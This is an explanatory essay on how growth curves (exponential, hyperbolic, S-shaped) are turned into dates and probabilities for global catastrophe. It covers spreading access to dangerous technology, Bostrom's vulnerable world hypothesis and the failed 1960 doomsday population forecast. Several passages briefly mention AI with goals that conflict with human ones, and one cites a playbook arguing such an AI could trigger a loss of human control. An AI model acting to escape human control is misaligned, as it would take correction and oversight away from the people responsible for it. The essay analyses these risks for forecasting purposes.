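# Whether exponential technology growth continues, and what that means for the timing of global catastrophe

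## How does a growth curve turn into a date for a catastrophe?

Forecasts of technological catastrophe try to estimate when a technology might seriously harm the whole world, or how likely it is to do so. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, name viruses built with synthetic biology and AI with goals that conflict with human ones as the main candidates, and nanotechnology and the spread of nuclear weapons as lesser ones. Nearly every such forecast assumes that something will keep multiplying at some pace, whether computing power, the abilities of AI systems, the number of people with access to a laboratory technique or the size of the economy. The forecast date depends heavily on that pace. If a danger begins once some capability has grown a thousandfold, it is about three years away if the capability doubles every four months, and two centuries away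 if it doubles every twenty years.

Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* defines a global catastrophe loosely, as an event that does "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Forecasters need a threshold they can check, and they often use the death of 10% of humanity, which today means roughly 800 million people. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies that threshold to engineered diseases. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed an estimated 3 to 6% of the world's population, would not meet it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most global catastrophes would leave survivors able to recover, so a date for one kind of event should not be used as a date for the other.

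### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant percentage rate. The equation is

x(t) = x0 × 2^(t/T)

where x0 is the starting value and T is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to become twice as large. Exponential growth need not be fast. An economy that expands by 3.5% a year grows exponentially, with a doubling time of twenty years. To convert a yearly growth factor into a doubling time in years, divide the natural logarithm of 2 by the natural logarithm of the factor. The research group Epoch AI, in its *Data Insights* of October 2026, reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and the conversion gives a doubling time of nine months.

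If the percentage rate itself rises, so that each doubling is quicker than the last, the growth is super-exponential. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme case:

x(t) = C / (t_s − t)

Here C is a constant and t_s is the singularity date, at which the curve becomes infinite. The next doubling always takes half of the time that remains before t_s. If it takes two years, the one after it takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and the endless series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail by t_s. A well-known 1960 forecast, based on a curve of this kind fitted to world population, put the singularity date at 13 November 2026.

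An S-curve looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The standard case is the logistic curve, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write as a rule for the speed of growth:

dx/dt = k × (1 − x/L) × x

The constant k is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. While x is much smaller than L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a halt. Growth speeds up until x reaches half of L, then slows.

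In the table each curve starts at 1 with a first doubling of about two years, and the S-curve has its ceiling at 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 7.5 |
| 10 | 32 | – | 24 |
| 14 | 128 | – | 56 |
| 20 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

### Counting doublings up to a threshold

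The simplest way to get from a curve to a date is to suppose that danger begins when some quantity reaches a particular level. Under exponential growth the wait is then the number of doublings still needed, multiplied by the doubling time:

wait = T × log2(threshold / present level)

A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. Each doubling time in the next table corresponds to some real-world trend. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's figure for chip sales is nine months. Shovelain and Turchin assume two years for technologies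 that follow Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip. At 3.5% annual growth, the economy doubles in about twenty years.

| Doubling time | Wait for a 1,000-fold rise | Wait for a 10,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 9 months | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| 20 years | 200 years | 266 years |

The thresholds behind the two columns of waits differ by a factor of ten. An error that large in the threshold changes the wait by only 3.3 doublings, or thirteen months at a four-month doubling time. But an error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait. If the doubling time were seven months instead of four, a thousandfold rise would take 5.8 years instead of 3.3.

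METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) contains a real example of both errors. In its data from 2019 onward, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR extrapolated that trend to estimate when AI could complete month-long tasks half the time. Measurements wrong by a factor of ten would move such dates by only about two years, because tenfold growth takes about 3.3 doublings of seven months each. Fitting the trend to data from 2024 and 2025 alone brought the month-long date forward by about two and a half years, a slightly larger shift than a tenfold measurement error would cause.

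Even a forecast that allows for this can soon prove wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, started from a leading time horizon of about five hours. At the long-run pace of a little under two doublings a year, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that the trend had sped up and raised the median forecast to 24 hours. By early March a new model's time horizon had been measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

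Under hyperbolic growth, the choice of threshold hardly affects the date of the catastrophe. On the curve in the first table, the quantity reaches 100 times its starting level two weeks before the singularity date and 1,000 times about a day and a half before it. Nearly all the uncertainty about timing comes from the singularity date.

In this method, the arithmetic is much easier than choosing a quantity that governs the danger and knowing the level at which danger starts. If that level is wrong, even a robust date for reaching it is of little use. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world's data centers hold about 20 million AI chips and that a nine-month doubling time would bring the number to about 200 million by the end of 2028. That calculation is right to within a couple of months, but nobody has shown that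 any particular number of chips is dangerous. There is a better case for using the time horizon, since METR argued in 2025 that it relates directly to real-world outcomes and that AI able to carry out month-long projects would bring enormous potential benefits and risks. But METR did not name a time horizon at which a catastrophe becomes possible.

### Adding up a yearly risk

Crossing a threshold also need not bring the catastrophe at once. Many dangers are better described by a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the probability that a catastrophe has happened by a given date. To find it, multiply together the chances of getting through each year and subtract the result from 1. With a constant yearly hazard h, the cumulative risk over N years is

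1 − (1 − h)^N

Shovelain and Turchin calculate the hazard from the number of groups able to cause the disaster. If each of n groups has a yearly probability p of causing it, the chance of avoiding it for N years is (1 − p)^(n × N). In their example, 100 groups each carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, for a combined hazard of about 0.1% a year. Cumulative risk then reaches 10% after roughly a century and 95% only after some 3,000 years. The formula treats the groups as independent and equally dangerous, which real laboratories or governments are not.

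Steady growth raises the hazard rate, which shortens these long waits a good deal. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) calculates that a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of actors able to end a civilization rises by 1% a year. Hazard can also fall while technology advances, and it can change in ways that a growth curve for weapons technology would not have predicted. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) notes that the end of the Cold War made an all-out nuclear exchange far less likely, and that a new standoff between superpowers could raise the danger again.

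A model can also combine a threshold with a hazard rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* assumes one yearly risk of a catastrophic pandemic up to a certain date and a different one from then until 2100, a period it calls the time of perils. As an invented example, suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year now and 1% a year once a technology has improved a thousandfold. The cumulative risk over the next 75 years is then 52% if the technology's doubling time is four months, 50% if it is nine months, and 44% if it is two years. If the doubling time is twenty years, the technology doesn't reach the threshold within the period, and the risk is 7%.

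Shortening the doubling time from two years to four months brings the threshold forward by more than sixteen years but raises the cumulative risk by only eight percentage points. Over such a long period, the risk depends more on whether the dangerous technology arrives at all and how high the hazard is once it does. Even in the fastest case, where the threshold is reached in the fourth year, the cumulative probability of a catastrophe doesn't reach 50% until more than 70 years from now.

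### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Whether the technology arrives at all depends on whether growth stops first, which is hard to predict from historical data. A logistic curve divided by the exponential it follows at the start equals 1 − x/L, where x is its current value and L is its ceiling. The curve is therefore 1% below the exponential at 1% of its ceiling, and only 10% below at a tenth of its ceiling. These gaps are small compared with the errors in real measurements. For example, the 12-hour time horizon that Cotra reported had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Yet a logistic quantity at a tenth of its ceiling has only tenfold growth left, and its turning point is about 3.2 doubling times away, or little more than a year if it has been doubling every four months.

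According to Sandberg and colleagues, the problem is that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate k but almost none about the ceiling L, because the ceiling has not yet had much effect. They construct a family of S-curves that are perfectly exponential up to half the ceiling and bend only afterwards, so even infinitely many error-free measurements below that point could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. They also simulate two epidemics in populations with different immunity and incubation periods. The case counts match for 18 days and then diverge strongly.

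Forecasters who fit an S-curve anyway tend to mistakenly place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes the same bias towards low ceilings and recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling when there are several. Sandberg and colleagues point to decades of forecasts that world oil production was about to peak, made while production kept rising, and to a July 2020 paper that predicted COVID-19 would end with 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

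A more recent example comes from AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. The curve fitted the data far more closely than METR's exponential, but the two fits are only loosely comparable. METR fitted the logarithms of the time horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves, which gives most of the weight to the few most recent models. A logistic curve can only double once after its turning point, so with the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025, the fit implied a ceiling of a few hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

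That result is evidence against the low ceiling but not against higher ones. Ge and colleagues had cautioned that data alone could not rule out either an exponential or a plateau, and that is still true of the longer record. Evidence about a ceiling has to come from knowledge of whatever will eventually restrict the growth, rather than from the curve. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than exist, whatever the early case counts look like.

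The closer a hidden ceiling is above the threshold, the more it would delay the crossing. If the threshold is again a thousand times the present level, a ceiling at 10,000 times the present level would delay the crossing by less than a fifth of a doubling time. A ceiling at 2,000 times would delay it by a full doubling time, and one at 1,100 times by about three and a half. With a ceiling at 900 times, growth would never reach the threshold. In all four cases, today's measurements would be within about a tenth of one percent of a pure exponential.

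## How fast does risk rise when a dangerous technology keeps getting cheaper?

When a dangerous technology gets cheaper, more people can use it, and every new user adds a little to the chance that somebody causes a disaster. How fast the total risk rises depends on how many users there are, how quickly their number grows and how dangerous each one is.

### A fixed number of actors

The simplest model has a constant number n of people or groups, each with the same yearly risk p. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos uses it to find the median survival time, by which there is an even chance that one of them has ended civilization:

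median wait = ln(0.5) / (n × ln(1 − p)) ≈ 0.693 / (n × p)

Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for the biotechnology part of the estimate. The median was decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about human psychology and society.

The aim was to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in a universe with so many planets. Half of the remaining civilizations die out in each median period, so after 80 periods only one in 10^24 is left. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had already argued that any species able to build rockets will soon work out its own genetic chemistry, and will die out when some individual designs a pathogen to kill everyone.

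Small individual chances add up quickly in such a model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) gives the example of 500 people, in a world of 10 billion, who each have a 1% chance per decade of setting off total destruction by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is 99%, and the median wait is about 17 months.

Sotos later applied the formula to AI. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) counts a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, as one more actor able to end civilization. If only one person already had that power, adding a second, equally dangerous actor would halve the median time until civilization ends. But if there are already 100 actors, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of ending civilization, adding one more shortens the median only from 693 years to 686.

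The effect is so small because the calculation gives the newcomer the same yearly chance of ending civilization as every other actor. The same paper cites scholars who in 2008 gave 5% odds that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100, or about 0.056% a year. An actor with that yearly chance of ending civilization would add as much risk as 56 of the others and cut the median to 445 years.

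### When the number of actors grows

Now let the number of actors grow at a continuous rate k, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the doubling time. For a doubling time of two years, k is about 0.35. If the combined hazard today is h0, after t years it is h0 × e^(kt), and adding it up over the whole period gives

H(t) = h0 × (e^(kt) − 1) / k

The chance of having avoided a catastrophe by then is e^(−H(t)), which falls to one half when H(t) equals ln 2. Without growth, this happens at the median wait M, so h0 = ln 2 / M. Putting that into the equation and solving for t gives the median wait with growth:

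t = ln(1 + kM) / k

If M is 600 years and the number of actors grows by 1% a year, the answer is about 195 years. If the number of actors doubled every two years instead, it would be 15 years.

The next table returns to Shovelain and Turchin's example of 100 groups, each with a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. The columns show the number of years until the cumulative risk reaches 5%, 50% and 95%.

| Number of actors doubles every | 5% | 50% | 95% |
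|---|---|---|---|
| never | 51 | 693 | 2,996 |
| 70 years (1% a year) | 41 | 208 | 345 |
| 20 years | 29 | 93 | 134 |
| 10 years | 22 | 56 | 77 |
| 5 years | 15 | 33 | 43 |
| 2 years | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| 1 year | 5 | 9 | 11 |

If the number of groups with access doubles every two years, it grows from 100 to about 24,000 by the median date, when the cumulative risk reaches 50%, and to more than 100,000 by the time that risk reaches 95%. The annual risk rises from 0.1% at the start to 24% in the median year. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from groups that do not yet have access.

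This also explains why the starting risk matters little. As with an error in a threshold, a tenfold error in the starting risk moves the date by at most 3.3 doublings (ln(10)/k), or 6.6 years here. In the example, the median is 9 years if each actor's risk is 1 in 10,000 and 22 years if it is 1 in a million. Even overestimating it a thousandfold would bring the median forward by only about 20 years. This is fortunate, because nobody can measure p for an event that has never happened. The doubling time matters far more, since raising it from two years to ten moves the median from 16 years to 56.

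### The "dangerous decade"

In Shovelain and Turchin's model, risk grows for three reasons: cheaper equipment increases the number of actors, each technology becomes more dangerous as it improves, and new kinds of risk appear. They conclude that cumulative risk goes from negligible to overwhelming within a few doublings. With a doubling time of about two years, this rise would happen within a "dangerous decade", which they thought could begin as early as the 2020s.

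The paper is an unfinished draft, and its calculation for a growing number of actors contains two mistakes. First, Shovelain and Turchin take the formula for a constant number of actors and insert the number at the end of the period, as if all of them had been there from the beginning. In one of the queries left in the text, they ask why this isn't allowed. It isn't allowed because each year has to be counted with the number of actors who had access in that year. By year 16 of their plotted curve, the substitution overstates the accumulated hazard about eightfold. Second, the curve grows as e^(0.5x), which doubles every 1.4 years, although the text describes a doubling every two years.

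These mistakes make the date much too early. The plotted curve starts from a single actor with a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year and reaches 50% after about 17 years. Correcting the sum at the same growth rate raises this to 21 years, and also using a true two-year doubling time raises it to 29.

But even after this correction, the rise in risk still takes about a decade. If the hazard starts low and grows exponentially, cumulative risk takes about 5.9 doublings to climb from 5% to 95%, whatever the starting point. That is just under twelve years if the hazard doubles every two years, but nearly 60 years if it doubles every ten. The claim of a single dangerous decade therefore depends on the doubling time taken from Moore's law.

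The calendar dates are much less well supported. In their table, Shovelain and Turchin set 2020 at year 10 of the plotted curve, where the risk is 1.4%, and they mark the years as illustrative. Taken literally, the curve gives a 37% chance of catastrophe by 2026. A steeper version, in which each actor also becomes more dangerous, reaches certainty before the end of 2022. No such catastrophe happened, but this counts against the dates more than against the general idea, because the starting date was arbitrary.

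In the steeper version, the yearly chance that any one actor causes the catastrophe rises from below 0.02% to above 100% within three years, after which the formula stops making sense. Another query in the draft is about whether the expression should stay below 1. The draft contains no evidence for such a rapid rise, so the finding that catastrophe becomes almost inevitable in a single doubling comes from the constants in the equation.

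A simpler way to include growing danger is to add the growth rates of the factors that multiply the hazard. If the number of actors and the danger from each both double every two years, the hazard doubles every year, and the median in the worked example falls from 16 years to 9. Growth in the number of independent kinds of risk can be included in the same way. The draft leaves open whether to add the probabilities of different risks, but the correct method is to multiply the chances of surviving each one, which is equivalent to adding the hazards. Shovelain and Turchin estimate that there are about ten kinds of risk. If that number also doubled every decade, the median would fall only from 9 years to 8.

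The number of people who can afford the equipment could also grow faster than its price falls. Shovelain and Turchin point out that wealth in the United States roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.59, so halving a price would triple the number of people able to pay it. If prices halved every two years, the number of actors would double about every 15 months, and the median time to catastrophe would be 11 years. However, that power law describes only the top of the wealth distribution, and people who can afford the equipment may not want it or know how to use it.

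Whether technologies grow more dangerous in this way is a modelling choice. For example, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* makes pandemics more frequent in its time of perils but not more severe. A pandemic that kills 1% of humanity has the same chance of killing 10% before and during that period. That chance is 16% when the model is fitted to forecasts by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and 12% when it is fitted to forecasts by subject experts.

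Work on the draft stopped in 2018, according to an opening note included when one of Shovelain and Turchin later put it online. The note's author had come to think that AI and warfare with billions of drones outweigh the other risks, but still believed that cumulative risk grows faster than exponentially. This is not quite right if the only change is steady growth in the number of actors. In that case, the chance of survival falls faster than exponentially, while cumulative risk comes to grow at about the same rate as the number of actors while it is small, then flattens out as it approaches 100%. The draft notes that human ageing follows the same mathematics, with the risk of dying rising exponentially with age in the Gompertz curve.

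### How far the result depends on its assumptions

In the formula, every actor has a new chance of causing a catastrophe each year. This fits accidents, since even a careful laboratory can have a leak in any year, but it fits malice less well. If a fixed share of people would destroy civilization and everyone else never would, the danger depends on how many people have ever had access, and another year with the same harmless people adds no risk.

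In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. If the share is one in a million, a group of 24,000 people has a 2.4% chance of including such a person, and a group of about 693,000 has an even chance. If 100 people have access to a dangerous technology and that number doubles every two years, it reaches 24,000 in about 16 years and 693,000 in about 25.

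Later users may also differ from the first ones. Bostrom expects that for several years a new destructive technology might be usable only by specialists in a particular kind of laboratory, where employers can screen applicants. The general public would get access later, without screening, and the chance that any one user causes harm could then rise.

Dependence between actors can lower or raise the risk. If one actor is enough to cause the catastrophe, shared causes of failure lower it. A thousand laboratories that would only ever fail together are no more likely to cause a disaster than one laboratory. But when a catastrophe requires many separate attacks, imitation can raise the risk. In Bostrom's example of a cheap nuclear bomb, hundreds of people would each have to destroy a city, and he expects the first attack to give others the idea. This makes the catastrophe more likely than it would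 be if the actors were independent.

Defences can change the result completely, but the equations in the 2018 draft leave them out. Suppose the number of actors doubles every two years while better defences cut the danger from each of them. If defences halve that danger every four years, the median in the worked example moves from 16 years to 28. If they halve it every two years, the hazard stays constant and the median returns to 693 years. If they halve it every year, the combined hazard shrinks and the total risk over all future time is only 0.3%, so the median formula has no solution. How fast the hazard rises or falls depends on the difference between the growth rate of actors and the rate at which defences reduce the danger from each, which can't be worked out from a fast fall in the price of dangerous equipment alone.

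Researchers in computer security have measured a hazard that falls over time. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) measures how long after publication 1,362 software flaws entered a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. In the best-fitting curve, the daily hazard declines as a flaw gets older. The sample leaves out flaws that attackers never used, and software can be repaired much faster than a population can be protected against a new virus. Still, this is an example of a published method of attack that is most dangerous at the beginning, whereas in the models of spreading access, danger rises from year to year.

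Access can also stop growing. If the number of actors in the worked example levelled off at 10,000, the median would be 17 years, hardly later than with unlimited growth. If it levelled off at 1,000, the hazard would never exceed 1% a year and the median would be 73 years. The date can therefore depend on whether access levels off within the first few doublings.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of slow spread. According to Bostrom, nine states had them 73 years after Hiroshima, and as far as anyone knows no other kind of group has ever had one. Growth from one state to nine in that time is a doubling about every 23 years. Bostrom partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts, and he also stresses that the necessary plutonium or highly enriched uranium is hard to make. The number of states is an imperfect measure of access, since many officers within one state may be physically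 able to launch its weapons.

No comparable count exists for most other technologies. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that nobody had yet presented a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. The models need such data to set their doubling time, which is otherwise taken from prices or transistor counts.

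Finally, the hazard might not rise in proportion to the technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of extinction risk from advanced AI, considers a case in which the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Exponential economic growth then raises the hazard by the same amount each year. If each two-year doubling in the worked example adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly hazard instead of doubling it, the median time to catastrophe is 51 years, and the cumulative risk climbs from 5% in year 12 to 95% in year 107. Shovelain and Turchin write that risk would still grow very quickly if some of the exponential terms were really linear. That holds if another exponential term remains, but if the whole hazard rises linearly, the dangerous period lasts about a century instead of a decade.

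### One unlucky invention

So far the danger has grown with the number of people who have the technology, but Bostrom describes a world in which danger can appear almost at once. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

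More exactly, Bostrom defines it as the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, that no reliable system exists for solving global problems, and that people and states have widely varying motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Many forecasting studies use a somewhat lower threshold, the death of 10% of the population.

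His main example begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard then thought of the chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. If it had needed only glass, metal and a battery, any student could eventually have made one, and nobody could have predicted this from earlier trends in the price of laboratory equipment.

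The more harm a single success causes, the sooner devastation would follow. Bostrom thinks that most cities might still escape destruction if five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. If the same effort could produce a pathogen able to kill billions, he expects that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. A black ball therefore turns a very low hazard into a very high one, whereas in the models of spreading access the hazard climbs over several doublings.

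The median formula can still describe the wait for the black ball, with inventions in place of actors. If every invention has the same small chance of being black and the pace of invention keeps doubling, the hazard of drawing a black ball doubles at the same rate. But nobody knows the chance per invention, or even whether it is above zero. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If there is a 30% chance that the urn contains a black ball, the cumulative risk of drawing one can never exceed 30%, however fast people invent things. The models of growing access reach near-certainty only because they assume that the catastrophe is possible.

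A vulnerable period begins when someone discovers the dangerous method and lasts until protection becomes affordable, so the order in which technologies arrive matters as well as their speed. For example, if a discovery creates a 10% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is 27% if a defence arrives after three years and 65% if it takes ten. Speeding up all technology equally could make this period start sooner but also make it shorter. Bostrom therefore recommends slowing down dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, and he notes that even a one-month delay could be worthwhile if the monthly risk is significant.

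Reducing the number of malicious people would help much less. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10%. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization varies just as widely. Halving the number of potential attackers matters only in the few cases where the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. Similarly, in the growth model, halving the danger from each actor delays the median date of catastrophe by only about one doubling time.

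Some of Bostrom's vulnerabilities don't depend on wider access, so falling prices and growing numbers of users are little help in predicting when they might lead to catastrophe. A few powerful states might gain a strong incentive to strike first if a new technology made missile submarines easy to find. A technology could also do enormous damage the first time anyone used it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. But in 1954, a bomb that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons yielded 15.

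*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that once the world is in a "state of vulnerability", a malfunction or an AI system with the wrong goals could set off a loss of human control at any time. It argues that such a trigger is very likely to occur eventually, and recommends planning on the assumption that one will. But even if a trigger is certain to come eventually, it could be far away. If the chance of a trigger is a constant 0.1% a year, the median wait is 693 years, and at 10% a year it is under seven. The argument therefore can't be used to predict timing without an estimate of that chance.

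### Many small harms

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that civilization could collapse without ever drawing a black ball. White and grey balls might be enough, because new technologies tend to depend on one another and to favour efficiency over spare capacity. If a system needs all of its N components to work, and component i fails with probability F_i, the probability that the system fails is

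1 − (1 − F_1) × (1 − F_2) × … × (1 − F_N)

A system with ten essential components, each with a 1% chance of failing, has about a 10% chance of failing. With 100 components, the chance is 63%. The calculation is the same as the one for dangerous actors, with components in place of people, and the median formula would also apply if the number of essential components grew exponentially.

If each of the 100 components had an independent backup that was just as reliable, the chance of system failure would fall from 63% to about 1%. Manheim doubts that real backups are that independent, since a second copy of a program has the same bugs as the first. In 2011, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from a single factory, which the tsunami in Japan had shut down. A study of companies in several industries found that 12 to 13% of their direct suppliers relied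 on the same supplier one step further back.

These cases show that hidden dependence is common, but they fall far short of the collapse of civilization. Manheim's argument for collapse assumes that critical systems keep getting more efficient and less resilient, that there is no simpler technology to go back to, that failures spread or strike many places together, and that these failures are rare enough for complexity to build up between them. He gives some evidence for each assumption, and names computer networks as a counterexample because their designers have deliberately made them resilient. He doesn't estimate how fast fragility grows, so his hypothesis doesn't predict when collapse would happen.

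It does suggest that timing would be hard to predict from experience. If small failures happen often, people notice the weakness while they can still return to an earlier system. Moderate spending on reliability makes failures less frequent without eliminating them, so society may have moved four or five steps beyond the last safe design before anything serious goes wrong. A long period without major failures could mean either that the systems are sound or that a larger failure is building up.

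## Why did the population curve that pointed to 13 November 2026 fail?

A hyperbola fitted to two thousand years of population estimates reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. World population was about 8.3 billion that autumn, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Few extrapolations of super-exponential growth have reached their singularity date, so this one offers a chance to see when and why such a curve stopped working.

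### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the way a population's size affects its growth. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, which produces an S-curve, and fruit flies in milk bottles do behave that way. But people can communicate and form coalitions, and a larger coalition may be better at overcoming natural hazards. In that case the growth rate could rise with the number of people. If it rises in proportion to the population N, then

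dN/dt = a × N²

where a is a constant, and the solution is a hyperbola.

To test the idea, Von Foerster and colleagues gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy one another. They let the exponent vary and found that this curve fitted best, with t as the year:

N(t) = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

An exponent of exactly 1 would make it a pure hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

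The .87 in 2026.87 falls on 13 November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) explains that naming a day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. It's harder to say how serious the rest was. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and wanted to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth would bring. The forecast also applied only if growth continued as it had for two millennia. Yet von Foerster's paper puts the accuracy of the date at about ten years, and it expresses considerable confidence that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, so that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

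The proposed remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. Population stays constant when the yearly birth rate equals one divided by the average lifespan. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, the birth rate had to fall by about half, to a little over two children per family. One suggestion was to tax larger families heavily.

The table compares the curve with the population figures that Kremer (1993) compiled in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. The growth rates are yearly averages over the ten years after each date.

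| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 3.1% | – |

For 2020 the formula gives 26.6 billion. The real population did not pass 8 billion until 2022.

### More people, more ideas

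The 1960 paper had little to say about how coalitions make a population grow. Kremer, an economist, supplied a mechanism with two parts. The first is that any number of people can use an invention without using it up. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many ideas, and technology will improve at a rate proportional to the population. The second part comes from Thomas Malthus. Better technology raises incomes, higher incomes let more children survive, and the extra people bring incomes back down. Population therefore grows as fast as technology allows. Together these give

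growth rate of population = c × population

which is the equation of 1960 again, with c as the strength of the feedback.

Kremer tested the theory on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra yearly growth, and the fitted line put growth close to zero at zero population, as the theory requires. Starting from the population of 1960, growth at that slope would make the population infinite in about 2023.

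A second test compared regions that had lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and nearly five people per square kilometre. The Americas came next, with about a third of a person per square kilometre, followed by Australia. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the means to make fire, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates a 1 in 120 probability that the five regions would fall into this order by chance.

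But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The feedback would also have to be more than six times as strong as in Kremer's regression to reproduce the Old World's density in 1500. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the feedback exists than of how strong it is.

### The demographic transition

The world population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate. Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that modern growth came mainly from keeping children alive, through sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease. Once most children survived, families tended to have fewer of them. In this sequence, which demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall first, population surges, and then birth rates fall. The surge can't repeat, because child mortality can't fall much further once it is low. According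 to news.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026*, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at a research institute near Vienna, made the same point to the Austrian news agency APA and added that biological limits on fertility ruled out hyperbolic growth in the long run.

Limits on birth rates meant the 1960 curve had to fail by about 2007, even if nobody had wanted a smaller family. Few countries have ever recorded much more than 50 births a year per 1,000 people. A world with that birth rate and no deaths would grow by 5% a year, and the curve's growth rate passes 5% in 2007.

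In fact the growth rate peaked more than forty years before that. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, puts the peak in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper's publication. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in the 1960s in Kremer's figures and has not been as high since.

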